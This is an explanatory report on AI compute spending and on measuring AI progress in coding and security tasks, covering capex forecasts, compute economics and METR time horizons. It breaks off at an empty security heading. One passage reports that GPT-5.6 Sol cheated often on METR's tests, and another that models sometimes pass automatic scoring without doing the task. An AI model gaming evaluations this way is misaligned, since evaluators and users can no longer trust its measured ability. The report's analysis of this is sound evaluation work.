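# AI compute spending and progress in automated coding and software security

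## What does AI spending buy, and how is skill at software work measured?

Developers do a very large amount of computation once to produce an AI model that writes and analyses computer code, then a much smaller amount each time somebody gives the model a task. Companies now spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on the specialised chips and data centres used for both. Meanwhile, the models have gone from answering questions that take a programmer seconds to finishing programming and security jobs that take a skilled person hours. Working out how much of this progress comes from the spending requires a few terms from accounting, computing and testing.

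### From a dollar to a calculation

Capital expenditure, or capex, is money a company spends on long-lived assets, which in AI are mostly data centres and the chips inside them. *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the resources behind AI, puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power. Computing hardware accounts for $30 billion of that capex, or about 68%. The other $14 billion pays for the building, its cooling and electrical equipment, labour and land.

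That hardware ages quickly, so its owner has to recover the price within a few years. In a model of a one-gigawatt site, Epoch AI estimates that each dollar of servers and networking costs the owner about 24 cents a year, including the return that investors expect, and that owning and running the whole site costs about $8.5 billion a year. That total rises to about $13 billion if the computing equipment lasts three years and falls to about $7 billion if it lasts seven.

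The company that pays the capex is often not the one that makes the model. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent it from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Much of the world's AI hardware is also used for other work, such as choosing what appears in social media feeds. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced AI developers together had access to less than half of global AI computing capacity at the end of 2025. Headline capex totals are therefore considerably larger than the amount that goes to the leading coding models.

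Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Its unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers with decimal points. The Nvidia H100, the chip that analysts use as a common measure, can perform at most about 990 trillion of these per second. In practice chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other, and the share of the peak that they achieve is their utilisation. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, give a formula for converting FLOP into dollars. Turned round, it gives what a dollar of chip rental buys:

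> FLOP per dollar = peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600 ÷ price per chip-hour

They assume a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour and a utilisation of 15% to 35% in the main phase of training. At $2 an hour and 25% utilisation, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP, the low end of Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI's 2024 model GPT-4o, would cost a little over $20 million. Across the full ranges, a dollar buys between 1.8 × 10¹⁷ and 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, so any conversion between money and computation is rough unless the developer has published its own figures.

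Price-performance, the computing power per dollar of chips, has grown by 49% a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Spending and compute therefore grow at different rates, so a forecast for one can't be used as a forecast for the other.

### Training, experiments and inference

A language model is a very large file of numbers, and training compute is the compute a developer uses once to set them. In the first and longest phase of training, the model repeatedly predicts the next piece of a text, and the training software slightly adjusts the numbers to improve the predictions. Reinforcement learning (RL) usually comes later. The model tries tasks, and the software adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely.

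Before a developer commits to a large training run, it does many smaller ones to find out which methods work. The compute used in these smaller runs is called experimental compute. It mainly produces knowledge, including how to improve algorithmic efficiency, which means reaching a given level of performance with less compute than before.

Inference compute is the computation a finished model uses each time it works on a task. Models read and write text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of one, and providers bill by the token. Every token the model writes requires another pass through the file of numbers that makes up the model.

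Final training runs are a small part of AI companies' spending on compute, although public discussion focuses on them. Epoch AI estimates, from press reports of investor documents, that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024 and about $1.8 billion on inference. Final training runs for released models accounted for about a tenth of the $5 billion. Denain and Wu found the same pattern at two much smaller Chinese companies that had to publish accounts before listing their shares. The final-run share was about 23% at MiniMax and 12% at Z.ai. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so their share of the FLOP performed is probably lower than their share of the spending. Epoch AI estimates that by 2025 OpenAI's compute was split about evenly between research and development and inference.

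A finished model is a file that costs almost nothing to copy, so the cost of training is spread across all the tasks the model performs, while inference adds a new cost with each task. If a training run costs $100 million and customers bring the model a billion tasks, each task's share of the training cost is ten cents. With ten billion tasks, it falls to one cent. If each task also uses $2 of inference, that amount stays the same as customers are added, and it doubles to $4 if the model works twice as long. Developers must pay for training again with each new model, and they replace their models often. Epoch AI estimates that during the five months when GPT-5 and its update were OpenAI's flagship, inference alone cost $4 billion against revenue of $6 billion.

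Inference bills have become more important because of agents. An agent is a model that works in a loop. It issues a command, reads the result, and decides what to do next until it finishes or reaches its token budget, the most tokens it may use on one attempt. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compared token use with human working time and found that an agent uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, millions on one that takes an hour, and billions on one that takes a week. When a larger budget makes a given model succeed more often, the effect is called inference scaling.

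Cost per success is the total cost of all attempts, including failed ones, divided by the number that succeeded. An agent that costs $2 per attempt and succeeds one time in four therefore costs $8 per success, not counting the cost of paying a person to identify the successful attempt.

### Why code suits training and testing

Automated software analysis is the use of AI to read, test, repair and rewrite code and to find security flaws in it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) includes an ordinary coding task of this kind, which is to work out from sample files how to convert one data format into another and write a short program that does it. This takes a skilled person about 56 minutes. A typical security task involves a website's login form that pastes whatever the visitor types straight into a database command, so that a visitor who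 types a fragment of a command instead of a name can read other people's records. The analyst has to find the flaw, show that it can be exploited, and rewrite the code to fix it.

In both jobs, unlike most office work, a computer can check much of the result by running it. Running the conversion program shows whether it reproduces the sample files, and running the attack on the login form shows whether it returns the hidden records. After the repair, the attack should fail every time.

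Automatic checks help at three stages. In reinforcement learning, they let the training software score huge numbers of attempts without a person reading them. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review, attributes recent gains in coding and mathematics to this training method and adds that it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. During a task, an agent can run its own code, see the error and try again. AISI found that extra inference compute helps most in such work, while on a set of healthcare questions every model stopped improving within its usual compute budget. In testing, the examiner can mark thousands of attempts with little effort.

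Automatic scoring somewhat overstates the models' ability. A program can pass its tests and still be unacceptable to colleagues because it is unreadable or breaks a part of the system that the tests do not cover. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a regularly updated page from a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, acknowledges that agents' performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Models also sometimes pass the automatic scoring without doing the task, and METR has reviewers look for such cases before it publishes a result.

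### The yardsticks

The simplest measure is a pass rate, the share of a fixed set of tasks that a model completes. One widely used set, SWE-bench Verified, consists of real problems from open-source projects, filtered so that a computer can check each solution. Pass rates are easy to understand, but a score of 60% means little to someone who does not know how hard the tasks are. Once models pass nearly every task, the pass rate no longer shows which model is better.

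Security testers also measure pass rates on capture-the-flag tasks. The tester hides a string of characters (the flag) behind a weakness in a program, and anyone who produces the string has evidently exploited the weakness. Each task is self-contained and tests one skill. A cyber range is closer to a real intrusion. It is a simulated computer network in which the attacker has to move from machine to machine, and each step depends on the earlier ones. AISI estimates that a human expert would take about 20 hours to complete its range "The Last Ones".

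Kwa and colleagues at METR proposed the time horizon to put weak and strong models on one scale. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long skilled people take, that it completes at a stated success rate. They collected more than 800 timed attempts by professionals with about five years' experience on average, and estimated each task's length as the geometric mean of the successful times, which a few very slow attempts distort less than an ordinary average. For 21 tasks they had only researchers' estimates. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and a program marked every attempt as a success or a failure.

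Success falls as tasks get longer. OpenAI reports the same pattern from its own research work: its agents succeeded on an estimated 46% of tasks of two to four hours in October 2026 and on 35% of those of four to eight hours, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). METR fits a smooth S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, through the results for each model:

> probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (ln h − ln t)))

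Here t is the time that a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls with length. When t equals h the exponent is zero and the probability is exactly one half, which is why h is the 50% horizon. To get the 80% horizon, one looks for the shorter task length at which the same curve passes through 80%; it works out as h × e^(−1.386/β). Take a model with a 50% horizon of two hours and a β of 0.86, a value that makes the 80% horizon five times shorter, in the middle of the four-to-sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found. The curve then gives these predictions:

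| Time a person needs | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% |
| 24 minutes | 80% (the 80% horizon) |
| 2 hours | 50% (the 50% horizon) |
| 10 hours | 20% |
| 40 hours | 7% |

The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, as people often assume. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. An agent with a two-hour horizon also doesn't have an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours, and METR found that on tasks of about that length it always succeeded on a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The people used for comparison are new to the work, like a new hire or a freelancer. When Kwa and colleagues gave outside contractors some real jobs from METR's own code, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained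 it.

The choice of curve also adds some error. The curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit the easy and hard tasks separately. As a result, a model's 80% horizon can fall when the model gets better at very hard tasks, as METR (2026) acknowledged in a note on limitations. In March, METR (2026) reported that other reasonable curves would lower recent models' 50% horizons by up to 35% and raise their 80% horizons by up to 100%. The 50% horizon is therefore steadier, though an employer would probably care more about the 80% horizon. The choice of tasks matters more, often changing the estimates by a factor of two in either direction. The set had only about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, and METR calls values above 16 hours on that set unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) is an update that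 adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America.

### Doubling times and logarithmic axes

Researchers usually state growth in this field as a doubling time, which is how long a quantity takes to double. The yearly growth factor is 2 raised to the number of doublings in twelve months. A doubling time of four months gives three doublings a year, or growth by a factor of 8. A doubling time of seven months gives about 1.7 doublings a year, or growth by a factor of about 3.3. Over two years, a one-hour horizon would grow to 64 hours at the first rate and to just under 11 hours at the second.

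The compute behind the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Epoch AI also expresses this rate as a doubling every 5.2 months, or as 0.7 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) a year.

On an ordinary chart, steady doubling looks like a flat line that suddenly shoots up. On a logarithmic axis, where the distance from 1 to 10 is the same as from 10 to 100, it becomes a straight line. A steeper line means a shorter doubling time, and an upward bend means the doubling time is shrinking. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the horizons of models released from 2019 to early 2025. They trusted its slope more than any single point on it, since an unusually easy or hard set of tasks shifts the horizons of all the models together. If every measured horizon were ten times too high, the slope would be the same, but each milestone would arrive about 23 months later than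 the line predicts, assuming a seven-month doubling time.

That argument assumes that a tenfold increase in time horizon means much the same anywhere on the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used 228 tasks and 26 models to re-estimate how a task's difficulty for AI varies with the time it takes a human, and found that difficulty barely changes between 2 and 30 minutes. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Some of the speed with which models crossed the lower range may be a result of measuring their skill in human time.

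Charts of skill against compute often use a logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis only. A straight line on such a chart shows diminishing returns, because each tenfold increase in compute adds the same number of percentage points. If going from 1 million to 10 million tokens raises a pass rate by ten points, the next ten points take another 90 million tokens.

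## How fast is spending on AI compute growing, and what limits it?

Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Oracle together spent $230.4 billion on property and equipment in their most recent quarter, up from $105.8 billion a year earlier. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* takes both totals from the companies' filings with the US securities regulator. These companies are known as hyperscalers because they run computing services on a very large scale.

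The growth rate depends on which companies and spending are counted. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) leaves out Oracle and includes finance leases, which are long rentals that accountants treat much like purchases. On that count, the other four companies spent just over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, compared with growth of 118% in the PYMNTS totals.

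The next table shows how unevenly the four are growing and how much of the spending each can cover. Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations bring in, minus its capex. Most of the figures are Fitzgerald's, but Microsoft's growth rate comes from ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה*, and the cash flows come from the Financial Times via Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

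| Company | Capex, Q3 2026 | Growth on the year | Free cash flow, Q3 2026 | Planned capex for 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $78.7bn | 118% | −$33.5bn | $220bn |
| Alphabet | $51.4bn | 114% | −$9.1bn | $195–205bn |
| Microsoft | $45.2bn | about 30% | +$18.6bn | $170bn |
| Meta | $34.9bn | 80% | −$2.1bn | $135–145bn |

Some of this money has little to do with AI. D'Innocenzio (2026) points out in *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results* that Amazon's $220 billion also pays for robots and satellites. Amazon's cloud division accounted for $51.1 billion of the $78.7 billion in the table. Alphabet put about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending into servers and networking equipment and the rest into data centres. The 65% share is close to the 68% that Epoch AI assumes for a typical AI site.

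In January, the four companies planned to spend a total of about $640 billion in 2026. By July, the planned total had risen to $720–745 billion. In October, the top of that range fell to $740 billion because Microsoft cut its plan by $5 billion, blaming late deliveries of capacity by other companies.

### Forecasts for 2027 and 2028

Amazon has told investors it will spend "meaningfully more" in 2027, and Alphabet expects its capital spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will probably spend a combined trillion dollars.

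Other forecasters' figures aren't comparable because they count different things. The Swiss bank UBS has the broadest capex forecast, which covers AI capex and is reported by Asianet Newsable. TrendForce, a market-research company, counts all capex by nine cloud companies, four of them Chinese, according to Evertiq's *AI server shipments forecast raised to 31% YoY in 2026*. A Barron's article in Mint gives the consensus of Wall Street analysts for the five companies in the PYMNTS count, and LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* reports a Bank of America forecast for the hyperscalers. Gartner, another research company, counts only AI servers, whoever buys them, according to a separate Asianet Newsable article.

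| Forecaster | What it counts | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UBS | AI capex, 80% of it by Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and SpaceX | $1.0tn | $1.4tn | $1.5tn |
| TrendForce | All capex of Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle, ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu | over $0.89tn | about $1.3tn | – |
| Analysts' consensus | All capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle | $0.80tn | over $1tn | – |
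| Bank of America | Capex of the hyperscalers | – | up to $1.16tn | – |
| Gartner | AI servers only, all buyers | $0.53tn | $0.96tn | – |

The capex forecasts nearly agree when they cover the same companies. TrendForce attributes almost 90% of its 2026 total to the five American companies, or about $0.8 trillion, which matches the analysts' consensus. If that share holds in 2027, TrendForce's forecast for the five is about $1.17 trillion, close to Bank of America's $1.16 trillion. UBS seems to count nearly everything its five named companies spend as AI capex. It attributes 80% of its 2026 total, or $800 billion, to them, and the published plans of the first four plus the $88 billion that Finance.ua gives for SpaceX come to slightly more than that.

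All the forecasters in the table expect growth to slow. TrendForce forecasts growth of about 90% in 2026 and nearly 50% in 2027. UBS forecasts 40% in 2027 and 7% in 2028, which is the table's only forecast for 2028.

Forecasts of this kind have recently been far too low. Barron's found that analysts have raised their estimates for the 2027 fiscal year by an average of 183% since first making them, compared with a typical revision of 33% over the past decade. The estimate for Alphabet rose from $82 billion to $301 billion. SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, could be another surprise. According to Finance.ua, it plans to spend $278 billion in 2027, more than three times this year's figure.

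*Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026* (Saxena, 2026) gives a much lower projection from an equity analyst, who expects Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028. If that total starts with 2026, it is hard to believe. The four companies plan to spend at least $720 billion this year, which would leave less than $1.1 trillion for 2027 and 2028 combined. Their total spending would have to fall sharply while Amazon and Alphabet say theirs will rise.

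### From dollars to compute

The cost of training a leading model rises 3.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's figures from November 2026, and the price-performance of AI chips improves 1.49-fold. Multiplying the two gives the growth in compute that the money should buy:

> 3.5 × 1.49 ≈ 5.2

This is close to the fivefold yearly growth that Epoch AI measures in training compute. The match is partly coincidence, because the fivefold figure is an average since 2020 and the price-performance figure starts in 2023. Price-performance also improves in jumps. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's next generation of chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the historical improvement in price-performance at about 30% a year, which would make the product 4.6. At either rate, spending accounts for most of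 the growth and better chips for roughly a quarter or less. Epoch AI has little data on the training of closed models since early 2025, so nobody outside the laboratories can be sure that the fivefold growth has continued.

Total supply is growing more slowly, because training budgets have grown twice as fast as total spending. The computing power of all the AI chips sold in a quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from roughly sixfold in 2023. Spending also accounts for this rate, since hyperscalers were raising their capex by about 70% a year and computing power per dollar was growing 1.49-fold (1.7 × 1.49 is 2.5).

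If the compute used by the largest training runs keeps growing 5-fold a year and the compute sold in new chips keeps growing 2.5-fold, the largest runs' share of the world's compute will double every year. (With steady growth in sales, the total compute in use eventually grows at the same rate.) If the largest run used 1% of the world's compute this year, the largest run would use 2% next year and 64% in six years, and in seven years it would need more than exists. Starting from 5%, the largest run would need all of the world's compute in less than four and a half years.

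Spending can also rise without buying more computation. AI servers need large amounts of memory, and Gartner calls the rise in server prices caused by more expensive memory "memflation". It lists this among the reasons for its forecast that spending on AI servers will grow by 81% in 2027. For illustration, if memory prices added 25% to the price of an otherwise identical server, 81% more spending would buy only 45% more servers. Epoch AI's price-performance figure would miss some of this increase, because it includes spending on chips but not on memory that the server's builder buys separately.

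TrendForce forecasts a similar gap for 2026, with capex growing about 90% and AI server shipments only 31%. Part of the gap arises because new servers hold more and faster chips than old ones, and because capex also pays for buildings. Rental prices are better evidence of inflation. Epoch AI reported in May that the hourly price of renting an AI chip had risen about 30% during 2026, so a laboratory renting its chips got about 23% less computation for each dollar.

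### How much of the world's compute the laboratories use

A laboratory can grow its training runs faster than the world's supply of AI compute as long as it can keep taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20%. Adding xAI brings the total to 20–30%.

OpenAI disclosed that its data centres had 1.9 gigawatts of power capacity, which Epoch AI converts into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. The world total is harder to estimate, because some chips that Nvidia and others have sold may not be installed yet. Sales up to the end of 2025 came to about 20 million H100-equivalents. If chips take three months to go into service, 16 million were working, and if they take six months, 12 million were. OpenAI's 1.7 million would be 11% of the first total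 or 14% of the second.

Anthropic's figure is less certain. Epoch AI estimates it at a million H100-equivalents or more, based partly on an internal OpenAI memo about Anthropic. Google owned about a quarter of the world's AI compute, but about half of its machine-learning capacity served cloud customers, and its own products used some of the rest.

Epoch AI estimates that inference rose from about a quarter of OpenAI's compute budget in 2024 to about half in 2025. The other half, research and development, therefore used roughly 5–7% of the world's compute. If final training runs still took a tenth of research and development compute, as they did in 2024, they used between 0.5% and 0.75% of the world's total.

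OpenAI's other computing needs would limit the growth of its final training runs well before the world ran out of chips. Those runs, at 0.5–0.75%, are a twentieth of OpenAI's total share. If their share doubled every year while OpenAI's stayed the same, they would take all of the company's compute in a little over four years, leaving none for experiments or customers. This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two different years and uses dollars instead of FLOP.

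OpenAI's share of the world's AI computing power has been rising. Its computing power grew about fourfold in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's stock roughly tripled in 2025. Epoch AI calculates that if two laboratories start with a combined 20% of the stock and quadruple their computing power each year while the world's triples, their share will double in about two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. Sustaining fourfold growth would require total AI capital spending to more than double each year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027, which Epoch AI considers feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up the whole economy.

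### Cash and debt

Until recently, the hyperscalers easily paid for their data centres out of earnings. In the first nine months of 2025, Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta generated $401.7 billion in cash from operations and spent $257.4 billion on capex, according to a tally on the Turkish investors' site hisse.net, *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*. In the same months of 2026, they generated $498 billion and spent $496.7 billion. The surplus shrank from $144 billion to about $1 billion because capex grew by 93% and operating cash by 24%.

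The latest quarter was worse. The five companies PYMNTS counted spent a combined $31.8 billion more than their operations brought in, and only Microsoft brought in enough to cover its spending.

At the pace of the first nine months, the four companies in the Turkish tally will take in about $660 billion in 2026. If that grows another 24% in 2027, they will take in roughly $820 billion. Spending $1 trillion that year would leave them about $180 billion short, close to the $163 billion shortfall in Bank of America's forecast.

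The five companies can probably raise that much. Alphabet and Meta have stopped buying back their own shares, which had cost them more than $66 billion in the first nine months of 2025. The five sold $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Goldman Sachs expects another $400 billion of borrowing in 2027, according to LaC News24. Alphabet raised $28.7 billion from notes and $12.4 billion from new shares in one quarter and ended it with $265.1 billion in cash and securities, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. A $5.2 billion payment for an old European fine reduced its cash flow that quarter.

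Amazon (2026) reports that its operating cash rose by 29% to $168.3 billion over twelve months, but that it still ended up $42.4 billion short because its purchases of property and equipment rose by $94.8 billion, mostly for AI. Meta is selling about $35 billion of shares and convertible stock and plans to sell up to $60 billion more, according to Portfolio.hu's *Óriási bejelentést tett a Meta* (2026). The chip companies Nvidia, AMD and Broadcom have said they might buy up to $5 billion of it. Orders are weaker evidence of demand when suppliers help finance the customers who place them.

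So a shortage of cash is unlikely to stop capex from rising in 2027, but it makes a second year of 90% growth hard to imagine. That would take the four companies' capex to almost $1.4 trillion and leave them more than $550 billion short.

Neoclouds, younger companies such as CoreWeave that rent out AI chips, are in a weaker position because they borrow heavily before they collect any rent. UBS notes that investors have been selling neoclouds' debt, and Gartner predicts more than 80% of neoclouds will stop operating independently by 2030. But they make up only about 8% of AI capex by UBS's count, and a new owner could still use their chips.

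### Investors' doubts

Alphabet's shares fell by more than 12% on the first trading day after its October results, although its cloud revenue had doubled. The four largest data-centre operators together lost almost $900 billion in market value, according to Finance.ua. Microsoft, the only one of the four with spare cash, ended with its value roughly unchanged.

PYMNTS reports that 52% of fund managers in Bank of America's November survey expected at least one hyperscaler to announce a cut in capex within six months. Only 16% wanted companies in general to invest more, the smallest share since May 2020. In October, Gartner warned that owners could have to write down the value of more than $3.5 trillion of AI infrastructure by 2030 because revenue from AI would not be enough to pay for it all.

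Customers seem less worried. In the latest results, cloud revenue grew by 103% at Google, 62% at Oracle, 48% at Microsoft and 39% at Amazon. PYMNTS surveyed 180 technology executives at large American companies, and none planned to cut their AI budget. However, the survey ran between May and July, before the autumn sell-off, and budget plans are easy to change.

Jessica Wachter, a finance professor at the Wharton School, told Barron's that worries about the spending are probably overblown. She argued that the growing revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, which are customers of the hyperscalers, proves that people will pay for AI. Anthropic's results give her argument some support, as its annualised revenue more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026, from $9 billion to $30 billion. But relying on these labs also means that a large part of the build-out depends on two customers. UBS would take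 slower revenue growth at the AI laboratories as a sign that the boom was turning, along with falling use of cloud capacity or AI prices that drop faster than usage rises.

Investors' disapproval has had little effect on plans so far. Alphabet's shares dropped 7% in July when it raised its capex plan, but it kept the higher plan in October. Long contracts also make a sudden cut difficult. According to *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September and another $152 billion of leases and similar obligations, some of which run past 2031. Meta has committed to about $825 billion. These sums cover many years, and Alphabet's include energy and inventory for resale, so they don't guarantee any particular level of capex in 2027.

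### Chips and memory

Chips are already scarce enough to affect prices. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are the most likely cause of the tight supply and the 30% rise in rental prices. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, said in October that the company was installing an AI chip about every 14 seconds, a pace of more than two million a year, and that customers were taking up the capacity almost as fast.

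Memory may stay expensive for longer. Gartner said in April that it didn't expect prices to ease meaningfully before late 2027, and its chief of research said in October that they could stay high into 2030.

The shortage has slowed the growth of supply but has not stopped it. Growth of 2.5 times a year is very fast for any industrial output. TrendForce has raised its forecast for this year's growth in AI server shipments from 28% to nearly 31%, and Google and Amazon are increasing production of chips they design themselves. A shortage like this raises the price of each unit of compute, so capex can match the forecast but buy less compute than expected.

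### Power and construction time

Epoch AI puts the typical cost of an AI data centre at $44 billion per gigawatt of server power, so a trillion dollars spent entirely on AI data centres would add about 23 gigawatts. One gigawatt is roughly what a million American homes use. OpenAI alone expects to grow from 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 to "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

Electricity needs grow more slowly than compute because newer chips do more computing per watt. OpenAI's power capacity tripled in 2025, while its computing power grew about fourfold. Epoch AI expects the growth in training compute, cost and power to continue through 2030. There is little evidence that a lack of power is holding back spending right now. Microsoft cut its plan because of late deliveries, but these could equally have been caused by delays in grid connections, chip supply or construction.

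Construction time is a firmer limit, at least for the next two years. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI, so most of those opening by the end of 2028 must already be under way. A company that decides in 2027 to build one usually won't get compute from it until 2029. Installing hardware in a finished building is much quicker. It took CoreWeave about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of the year.

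The largest known site, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million H100s. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion to reach 3.7 million by January 2028, which means the largest site would grow about 2.2-fold a year. If training runs kept growing fivefold a year, they would soon be too big for any single site to finish in today's training times. Developers would have to spread each run over several sites or run it for longer.

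## How fast are AI systems improving at coding and security tasks?

The newest results come from tests that researchers built because leading models had passed nearly everything in the older ones. In AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026), two OpenAI models break into a well-protected simulated company network in every run they complete. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues updated METR's time horizons with longer tasks. Newsroom America reports that some skills are still growing exponentially, though the models remain weaker at judgement than at coding.

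### METR's record for coding

The table below lists METR's 50% time horizons for leading models, newest first. Anthropic makes the Claude models and OpenAI makes the others. The figures for models up to Claude Opus 4.5 date from January, when METR (2026) enlarged its task set from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The figure for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026), and the range for GPT-5.6 Sol comes from the magazine R&D World.

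| Model | Date | 50% horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | 11 to over 270 hours, depending on the scoring | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | at least 16 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
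| o3 | April 2025 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min |

METR originally estimated GPT-5's time horizon at a little over two hours. Its estimate for the same model was 55% longer on the new tasks.

In March, METR corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a penalty that stops a fitted curve from following chance results too closely. The correction cut its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12. The January figures in the table predate the correction, so those for the strongest models may be somewhat too high.

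The doubling time depends heavily on which models the trend line includes. METR's January release gives these values for the old and new task sets:

| Models released since | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks | Growth per year, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 6.9-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

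Both task sets show faster progress in recent years, but switching to the new tasks was enough to shorten the post-2024 doubling time by almost a fifth. The new tasks lowered the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised those of newer models, which made the trend steeper.

AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later used METR's data to estimate that the 80% horizon has doubled every 4.2 months since OpenAI's o1-preview in September 2024, or every 4 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. That is roughly a seven- or eightfold increase each year, compared with 17-fold for the 89-day doubling time. The four-month estimate is probably the better guide to the recent pace because it includes newer models.

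The nearly flat range that Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes could explain part of the apparent speed-up, because the best models had horizons of about four minutes at the start of 2024. However, growth remained fast beyond that range. The horizon rose from one hour with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 to about 12 hours with Claude Opus 4.6 a year later, an average doubling time of 3.3 months.

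Errors in the human task times affect METR's time horizon estimates more than the trend in them. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated METR's analysis while allowing for uncertainty about how long each task takes a person. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but the horizons could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3.

METR averages only the successful human attempts, so a task that most people failed can look shorter than it should. Counting the failures raised the models' horizons by 28–47%. If METR gave the hardest tasks to its most capable people, their quick times would also make those tasks look too short and could change the doubling time, but this possible bias remains untested.

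### Why the longest horizons are unreliable

When a model passes nearly all the tasks, it fails too few to show the task length at which it would fail half the time. The estimate then depends on a handful of long tasks or on extending the curve past the longest one. Only 31 of METR's 228 tasks take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. It added its warning about values above 16 hours on the same day in May that it published a result for Claude Mythos Preview.

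GPT-5.6 Sol was even harder to measure because it cheated often. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same agent software. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*, METR normally counts an attempt as a failure if the model breaks the rules or exploits a loophole. Under that rule, GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon was 11.3 hours, close to that of Claude Opus 4.6.

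Counting the same attempts as successes raised the horizon to more than 270 hours. Leaving them out gave 71 hours, but this removed the data for several of the longest tasks, and the confidence interval ran from 13 hours to 11,400 hours (more than five years of full-time work).

METR considers none of the three values a robust measurement. The 11.3-hour figure may be too low, since a model that cheats on a task might have been able to complete it without cheating. The 270-hour figure counts finding loopholes as success, even though the model didn't do the work. METR's usable measurements on its January task set therefore effectively end with Claude Opus 4.6.

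The summary *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* reports that maintainers, the people who run software projects, rejected half of the AI-written changes that had passed the tests in the SWE-bench benchmark. They did so because the code was of poor quality or didn't follow the project's conventions.

### AISI's record for security

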